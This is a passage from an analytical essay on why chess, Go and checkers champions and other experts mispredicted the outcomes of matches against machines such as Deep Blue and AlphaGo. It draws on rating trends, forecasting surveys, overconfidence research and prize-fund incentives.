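The weakest part of the case against champions is the claim that the evidence favored the machine. A good check for 1997 is the pair of ratings that Monty Newborn, the computer scientist officiating at the match, gave before he left for New York. According to Comeau, in *On the scene with Deep Blue II*, Newborn rated Deep Blue at 2,700 on its 1996 results, plus at least 60 points for its doubled speed, and Kasparov at around 2,800.

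Those figures give Kasparov a lead of at most 40 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.56 per game, or 3.3 out of 6. If half the games are drawn, a player with that lead loses about one in four six-game matches. So a simple estimate from public information made Kasparov a slight favourite.

Lee was in much the same position. From what DeepMind had published by January 2016, a careful forecaster could have given him a 59 to 75 per cent chance of winning the match. In public, observers could only list what might have changed. SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* noted that DeepMind had trained the value network on 30 million positions for the Fan match and could use 100 million for the Lee match. It also mentioned more computing power and longer time limits, which would let the program calculate during Lee's turns. These changes all suggested that the program would be stronger, but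 not by how much.

Fan and Jennings had even less evidence, since neither had yet heard of a program that could compete at their level. In the four cases where a player wrongly predicted a win, the evidence available to the player did not clearly favour the machine. At most, it gave some of them reason to be less confident.

### What other people expected from the same matches

Other forecasters were often just as wrong as the champions. Schaeffer and Plaat report that, after the 1996 match, most experts predicted Kasparov would score at least four points out of six in the rematch, and that most of the computer-chess community did not yet expect Deep Blue to win. Four points out of six implies a rating lead of about 120 points, three times the lead implied by Newborn's figures.

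Kramnik was just as sure of a Kasparov win. Levinson, a computer scientist quoted by UC Santa Cruz before the rematch, also leaned towards Kasparov and called the idea of a Deep Blue victory "mind-blowing". He said Kasparov would not underestimate the machine. Kasparov probably did, but there is no sign that he was more optimistic than the people around him.

Opinion had been more divided the year before. Murray Campbell, another member of the Deep Blue team, recalled three weeks after the 1996 match that some people had predicted 6–0 for Kasparov and others a big win for the machine (Horgan, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, 1996). Levy reputedly forecast 6–0, but no report of this from before the match has been found. Newborn remembered that most chess players had expected Deep Blue to do much worse than the two points it scored.

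Campbell, a developer who had worked on the machine for years, had felt strongly that it would be as good as Kasparov. Kasparov won 4–2, the score he later said he had predicted. If both men remembered correctly, Kasparov judged that match better than Campbell did.

Before AlphaGo played Lee, a specialist in game programs told Scientific American that DeepMind might catch up with the best humans "within a year or two", but said of the March match, "I would put my money on the human." Lee held nearly the same view, except that he predicted a lopsided win.

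Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows that 571 forecasters gave AlphaGo a final 98 per cent chance of winning. But the question stayed open until 12 March, three days after the first game, when AlphaGo was already well ahead. The final figure therefore doesn't show what the crowd thought in February, when Lee made his forecast.

DeepMind did better because it had its own test results. But its press material mentioned an estimate of only 50:50, and Maddison said that after the win over Fan "no one expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did". In checkers, Schaeffer had a lot of private information and still expected Tinsley to win by at least twice the actual margin. In poker, Jason Les was more careful than the bookmakers, who made the professionals strong favourites against Libratus.

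People also overestimated machines. They expected a close match at the first Harvard Cup in 1989, but the grandmasters won 13½–2½. Müller and Schaeffer call the result a reality check after the excitement over Deep Thought and Hitech, two machines from Carnegie Mellon.

### When would a computer beat the world champion?

The best comparison between kinds of forecaster comes from the 1989 world computer championship, where 43 computer scientists and strong players guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. Levy and Newborn published the guesses. Whitley, who quoted the results in the 1993 discussion, gave the mean as 2005, excluding anyone who answered "never", and thought the median was about 2000.

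Other forecasts from those years can be set beside them. The last column counts from 1997, when Kasparov lost.

| Forecaster | Made in | Year named | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, by extending a graph of ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman, a strong player and programmer | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Robert Hyatt, author of Cray Blitz | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
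| Levy | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Bent Larsen | 1993 | About 2013 | 16 years late |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

Larsen, who beat a prototype of Deep Blue that year, called it "nonsense" to think that IBM could build a machine to beat Kasparov in 1994, and added, "Maybe in twenty more years." He was right about 1994, but his guess of twenty years was far too long.

Kaufman, an International Master, came closest of anyone in the table, although Larsen's answer suggests that strong players were too pessimistic about machines. Hyatt, a programmer, became less accurate as he learned more. By 1993 he had spent a couple of years on how a program should value a passed pawn with no friendly pawns beside it. Such a pawn can win a game or tie down the pieces defending it, and he could usually tell which better than his program could. He concluded that the solution was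 further away than most people had thought. The weakness he described was real, but a program could win a six-game match without fixing every weakness.

Seven readers in the 1993 discussion, including Hyatt, named a year or said "never". Their median answer was 2008, so these chess enthusiasts were about as pessimistic as the experts, even though Deep Blue won only four years after the discussion.

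These answers look better if the question was about clear superiority. Whitley took it to mean when a computer would be demonstrably stronger than the champion, and Hyatt also had a long match for the title in mind. Levy concluded after the 1997 match that Deep Blue belonged among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Karpov and Anand, so by this stricter standard computers had not yet clearly overtaken the champion. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz in 2006, a year after the survey's mean, and he thinks humans had no chance by around 2010, which would make Larsen's 2013 only a few years late.

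### The redrawn rating curve

In *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006), Campbell explained why people expected computers to take so long. Spicer asked him whether a line through the programs' ratings could have shown when they would reach a given level. Campbell said that people did draw the line, but they expected it to level off at about 2,200, the strength of a master. When programs passed 2,200, people redrew the graph to level off at 2,400, and later at 2,500. He was recalling this in 2005 and named nobody, so we can't tell whether these people included champions.

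Extending the trend in program ratings would have produced a good forecast. Hsu and colleagues wrote in 1990 that the best programs had passed 2,000 in 1979 and 2,200 in 1983, and that Deep Thought was now rated 2,552, a steady gain of about 50 points a year. They put Kasparov's record rating at about 2,900, apparently on the American scale, which runs higher than the international one. At that rate, a program rated 2,552 in 1990 would gain the remaining 348 points in about seven years and match Kasparov's record in 1997.

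The line pointed to the exact year partly by luck. It gives 1995 if Kasparov's rating is taken as 2,800, the figure more often quoted, and three ratings from three different machines are weak evidence of a trend. But both dates are closer to the actual year than the survey's median. Levy's graph, which used ratings from 1967 to 1985, gave 1994. Three years after drawing it, Levy answered 2014, so he seems not to have trusted its projection.

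Extending a different trend line gave a much worse forecast. Hsu and colleagues expected their next machine to examine a billion positions a second, compared with Deep Thought's 750,000. Looking one half-move further ahead took about six times as much computation and had been worth about 200 rating points. The new machine, about 1,300 times as fast, could look four half-moves further (6⁴ = 1,296) and gain 800 points, which would bring it to 3,400, or 500 above Kasparov. They thought with other improvements it would beat him, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

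In 1996, Horgan asked the team why its machine had not reached a rating of 3,200 by 1992, as the article had predicted. Campbell answered that they had never predicted that rating for themselves and that many people had misread a graph. He was right that the article had attached conditions, since the 3,400 in its text depended on the old relation between speed and strength continuing to hold. But the text also stated the authors' own belief that the machine could beat the champion, perhaps by 1992. Chung-Jen Tan, the team's manager, said simply that the project had taken longer than expected.

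Hsu's team wasn't alone in predicting too early a date. In Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990), Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer world champion within four years. Kasparov disagreed with the team's forecast of 1992. He accepted that a machine examining a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, but added, "But not Karpov and me!" He was right about 1992, but the machine that beat him in 1997 had only a fifth of that speed.

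If the old relation between speed and rating had held, searching 200 million positions a second would have made Deep Blue about 620 points stronger than Deep Thought, with a rating of around 3,220. Newborn's estimate before the rematch was 2,760, or perhaps 2,860 on the American scale. Extra speed was therefore adding much less strength than it had in the 1970s. People who expected a levelling-off were right that extra speed would help less, but ratings kept rising because developers kept making the machines faster and improving the programs in other ways.

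## Confidence, publicity and money as reasons for the predictions

Experts, programmers and bettors made many of the same mistakes as the champions, but only the champions were predicting their own results, in public and often with a large prize at stake. They may have overrated themselves. Or they may have said what the occasion called for, or what protected their financial interest in the match, rather than what they believed. Their skill may also have misled them, because an expert notices a program's odd moves, takes them for errors and gives them too much weight.

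Each explanation predicts something that the others don't.

| Explanation | What the champion says in private | His forecast of someone else's match against the machine | Effect of greater skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The same as in public | Better than his forecast of his own | Smaller errors |
| Performance | Less confident than in public | More candid | None in particular |
| Money | Less confident, and he wants guaranteed pay | More candid | None in particular |
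| Misleading expertise | The same as in public | Just as wrong | Errors as large or larger |

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) points out that psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation means thinking your performance is better than it is. Overplacement means wrongly thinking you are better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is accurate. For example, when people give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains some figure, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the figure less than half the time.

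Overprecision can distort a match prediction even if the player makes neither of the other errors. Suppose a Go champion's best guess is that he is 150 rating points ahead of a program. If he treats that guess as exact, he gives himself an 84 per cent chance of winning a best-of-five match. If he thinks he is equally likely to be 450 points ahead, 150 ahead or 150 behind, his chance falls to 67 per cent, although his best guess is still 150.

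Overestimation and overplacement tend to occur on different kinds of task. On easy tasks, people underestimate their own scores but believe they did better than others, and on hard tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about themselves and even worse information about everyone else.

Suppose a woman expects everyone to score about 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but finishes it feeling that she got 8. That feeling may be partly wrong, so she estimates her score at 7. She may also have done well partly because of her skill and not because the quiz was easy, so she guesses that the others got 6. If everyone, including her, got 8, she has underestimated her score by a point and wrongly thinks she is a point ahead. Her reasoning is still sensible, since Moore and Healy derive this pattern from Bayes' theorem.

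A champion knows his own strength from hundreds of rated games, but he may have seen only ten by the program, or none. His estimate of the program should therefore stay close to his earlier expectations, which depend mostly on older and weaker programs. This can lead him to overrate his chances even if he isn't vain. If he is wrong because he has seen too few games, his error should shrink as he sees more, whereas an error caused by vanity might persist however many he sees.

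### Players who forecast their own results

For *Overconfidence in Tournaments* (2010), Park and Santos-Pinto surveyed players at two Texas hold'em tournaments in California and a chess tournament in Portugal. Before play began, they asked players what percentage of the field they would finish ahead of, and paid them for accurate forecasts. A chess player earned €10 for a forecast within one percentage point of the actual result, less for a larger error, and nothing if the forecast was off by four points or more.

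Poker players overestimated their finishing position by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and chess players by 6 or 7. The poker forecasts were no better than random guesses. The chess forecasts were informative, and stronger players made smaller errors. The organisers had posted everyone's Elo rating at the entrance, but the chess players would have forecast better if they had fully used what they knew about their opponents. Only about 60 chess players took part. The question is also poorly suited to champions, because the eventual winner of a tournament can't overestimate his place in it.

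Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players from 22 countries, who had played for an average of 18.8 years. On average, the players put their true ability 89 Elo points above their ratings. Some may have been improving faster than their ratings showed, but a year later only 11.3 per cent of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while the top-rated players' estimates matched their ratings.

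An error of 89 points would lead a player to expect a score of 0.63 per game against an equally strong opponent, and a 72 per cent chance of winning a best-of-five match without draws. Lee Sedol made the most famous error by a champion. His forecast implied a lead of at least 136 points, but he was about 219 points behind in the published ratings. An 89-point bias would account for at most a quarter of that gap, and the top players in the survey showed no such bias.

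But knowing your own strength doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, followed members of a local bridge club for two months and had them predict their results before each session. They knew how good they were relative to the others, remembered their past results without bias and learned after every session how accurate their prediction had been. Yet they kept predicting results that were too good, especially the weaker players. Simons suggests that people may expect to "do better this time". A champion could likewise know his rating exactly and still expect an unusually good week.

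### From human rivals to machines

The direct evidence suggests that people overrate machines rather than themselves. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) compared people's estimates of themselves, of other people and of AI agents, and found that participants tended to overestimate the AI relative to their own performance. The participants were not champions, though. On Moore and Healy's account, people rank themselves too high against others at things they find easy. Few people find anything as easy as a world champion finds his own game, so champions might still overrate themselves against machines, as ordinary players do against people.

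In the same experiment, participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This result fits champions better. Kasparov seems to have assumed something similar about Deep Blue in 1997. He thought that only the best players in the world could find its bishop move in the second game, and he could not understand how the same machine had missed an "easy" draw at the end. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that Kasparov had missed the draw too, so it may have been harder than he thought.

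It is reasonable to assume that a person who grabs every undefended pawn is probably weak in most other ways too, but a program can be crude in one respect and extremely strong in another. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a related mistake. Participants predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose in a series of problems, and their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

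Studies of human competition therefore mainly measure how well champions judge their own ability, and elite players judge it well. When a champion's prediction about a machine was badly wrong, the champion more likely misjudged the machine.

### Public confidence and private belief

A champion has several reasons to sound confident in public, and one is to help sell the match. In April 1997, posters in New York showed Kasparov looking over a chessboard with the caption "How do you make a computer blink?", according to *Show Time!*, the opening chapter of Hsu's *Behind Deep Blue*. The auditorium held up to 500 people, most of whom paid $25 a game, so six full houses would have brought in at most about $75,000. The publicity was worth far more. Schaeffer and Plaat cite IBM as saying that the 1996 match generated over $250 million of free advertising.

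But a close contest is easier to sell than a one-sided one. A champion thinking mainly of the audience would have done better to predict a hard struggle, as Tinsley did in 1994. Lee's forecast that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 made his match sound less worth watching.

Boasting can also unsettle an opponent. It may affect a program's developers, who choose its openings and decide whether to accept a draw, but it can't affect the program itself. If champions boasted mainly to unsettle opponents, we would expect them to have boasted less before playing machines than before playing each other. We found no comparison of their predictions before the two kinds of match.

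Confident talk may also help a champion play well, by making him more willing to fight on in a difficult position. That probably works only if he believes what he says, so the overconfidence it causes would be real. Or he may be stating a target. *How accurate are runners' prospective predictions of their race times?* found that women were more likely than men to predict a faster time than they ran. The researchers hadn't told the runners how to make their predictions, and they suggest that women may have given the time they were aiming for. "I will win 5–0" could likewise be partly an ambition, especially in an interview.

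The best evidence that a champion's prediction was for show would be that he told friends one thing and reporters another. No such case is known from before any of these matches. Levy said after losing to Deep Thought that he had fully expected it, but he isn't known to have told anyone otherwise beforehand. The clearest case of someone whose forecast differed from his private fears is Schaeffer, a developer rather than a champion, before Tinsley's 1992 match.

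People overrate themselves even without an audience. Heck's surveys were anonymous, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, yet about 60 per cent of the players said their ratings were too low, four times as many as said they were too high. Heck told APS Observer, in *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, that such players had no reason to overstate their ability except that they believed what they said.

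*The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* tested the two motives more directly. Some participants could see the answers to one test, then predicted their scores on later tests without the answers. Among them, those who scored higher on a measure of self-deception overpredicted more on the second test, while a measure of wanting to impress others was not significantly related to overprediction. The high self-deceivers predicted 6.58 on the second test and scored 4.84. By the fourth, they predicted 5.74 and scored 5.11, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Most champions never played that many matches against a machine, so they had fewer chances to correct themselves.

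Champions' conduct in public also suggests that they were mostly sincere. Kasparov was exuberant before the audience after winning the first game in 1997. After the fourth, with the score level, Schaeffer and Plaat thought he looked "dejected and beaten", although he still had reason to keep up any show of confidence for the audience or the sponsor. Lee, too, lowered his forecast in front of the press on the eve of his match. But a prepared statement is easier to control than one's mood after an exhausting game, so Kasparov's gloom doesn't prove that everything he said beforehand was sincere.

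Later recollections can help here if we allow for hindsight bias, which *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* defines as exaggerating, once the outcome is known, how well one could have foreseen it. People with this bias remember their forecasts as closer to the result than they were. Kasparov's claim to have predicted 4–2 in 1996 and Levy's claim to have predicted 0–4 in 1989 both match the final score exactly, which is a reason to doubt them. Kasparov's admission that he had been too optimistic in 1997 and Jennings's memory of being "pretty confident" go against the bias, which would have made them remember more doubt than they had felt, though both men may have exaggerated for other reasons.

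### What the prize split shows

A champion who will be paid even if he loses has a reason to agree to a match he expects to lose, and to keep his doubts to himself until he has signed. His contract could therefore be better evidence of what he expects than his interviews. The prize fund for Kasparov's 1996 match with Deep Blue was $500,000, with $400,000 for the winner and $100,000 for the loser. Kasparov took home $400,000, according to HISTORY.com's *World chess champion Garry Kasparov loses game to computer* (2009). In 1997 the fund was $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser.

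Suppose the same total had gone entirely to the winner. Kasparov would have gained the loser's share, L, if he won, and given up L if he lost. If his chance of winning was p and we ignore ties, his average gain from the change would have been:

pL − (1 − p)L = (2p − 1)L

This is positive whenever p is above one half. A player who thinks he is the favourite and cares only about his average winnings should therefore prefer winner-take-all.

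| Kasparov's chance of winning | 1996 terms, average pay | 1996, winner takes all | 1997 terms, average pay | 1997, winner takes all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $250,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| 75% | $325,000 | $375,000 | $625,000 | $825,000 |
| 90% | $370,000 | $450,000 | $670,000 | $990,000 |

Winning was worth $300,000 more than losing in both years. The larger fund of 1997 raised both shares by the same amount, so it guaranteed Kasparov four times as much without increasing what he stood to gain by winning. If he thought he had a 90 per cent chance, the 1997 split lowered his expected winnings by $320,000 compared with winner-take-all, so it looks like a sign that he had doubts.

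But most people dislike risking such large sums. Suppose each doubling of a player's wealth is worth the same to him. With savings of $1 million, he should prefer winner-take-all to the split on the 1997 terms only if he puts his chance of winning above 61 per cent. With savings of $100,000, the threshold rises to about 80 per cent. A player who sincerely believed he had a 75 per cent chance of winning could therefore still prefer the split.

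Kasparov may also not have chosen how the prize was divided. IBM offered the $1.1 million in the autumn of 1996, according to *Kasparov defeated*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, but it is unclear who proposed the division in either year. IBM needed the world champion more than it needed to save $400,000, so the loser's share may have been a fee for playing. The alternative could have been a smaller winner-take-all prize, or no match. The larger guarantee is some evidence of caution if Kasparov asked for it, but almost no evidence of what he expected if IBM offered it.

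Levy's bets are better evidence, because he had no guaranteed fee and stopped betting once his confidence faded.

### Odd moves and visible mistakes

Skill could mislead a champion even if he were modest, sincere and unpaid. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006), Newborn recalled that when he made a mistake against a person, his opponent often failed to notice it because they thought alike. A program evaluates positions differently, so it makes different mistakes. If a human and a program each make ten equally serious mistakes, and an expert notices four of the human's and eight of the program's, he will think the program makes twice as many.

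He may also weigh those mistakes wrongly. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system to be less accurate when it failed at an easy task than at a hard one. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives a likely reason. People seem to judge what a system can see by what they can see themselves, so they underestimate its reliability when it makes an error that looks easy to avoid. More of a program's errors look easy to avoid to a grandmaster than to a club player, so this mistake should get worse with skill, whereas Heck found that ordinary overconfidence shrinks with skill.

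Deep Blue played many odd moves in 1997, and Schaeffer and Plaat write that the commentators loved to make fun of these "computer" moves. But its errors in the first game were less serious than those it made in 1996, and later analysis showed that it could have drawn.

Some of the computer's moves that looked like mistakes probably were mistakes. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalled that just before one of the matches his team had raised the value of king safety so far that the program could no longer distinguish a very bad king position from an extremely bad one. In the first game it weakened its own king's position with a move that "really looked bad". Hsu still wasn't sure what the right move would have been. He also said that younger players had learned from computers to play moves that people would once have considered insane, so experts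 had evidently been wrong about some of those moves.

The sixth game of the 1997 match shows how accurate knowledge of programs could mislead. Kasparov allowed a knight sacrifice because he thought a machine would not make it. According to Hsu, commercial programs did handle the position badly, giving up the attack to win back a pawn, and an International Master who played the position against them after the match beat them all. Hsu thought that even the 1996 Deep Blue would have lost. But his team had looked at the same position about two months before the match and found that the new version already preferred the attacking side. Kasparov's mistake can be explained by what he knew of other programs, without assuming that he overrated himself.

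Experts can also learn to see past the oddities in a machine's play. Hsu writes in his book that Benjamin, who played against Deep Blue daily, eventually could no longer be certain whether a move was the machine's or a top grandmaster's. Unfamiliarity with the machine may therefore have distorted predictions as much as the experts' skill did. These effects are hard to separate, because hardly anyone outside the team had seen the new machine play.

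Forecasts of other people's matches can help separate misleading expertise from overconfidence. Kramnik was sure that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue, although his own reputation wasn't at stake. He may still have been defending his profession. Newborn thought that grandmasters who said programs would never improve were "defending their turf" and in denial. That explanation doesn't fit the programmer Robert Hyatt, whose forecast grew more pessimistic as he worked on one of the programs' weaknesses. His forecast is the best evidence for the view that close attention to mistakes misleads, but it is only one case.

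An experiment could better distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could ask strong players to predict how an old program, whose results against humans are known, scored against a particular grandmaster. Some players would see only the program's moves, some only its earlier results, and some the moves falsely labelled as a human's. If seeing a program's mistakes misleads experts, those who saw only the results should forecast best, and the strongest players should gain the most from not seeing the moves. If players underrated the program only when they knew it was a program, prejudice would be a better explanation. If they forecast other people's scores well but their own badly, that would point to overconfidence.
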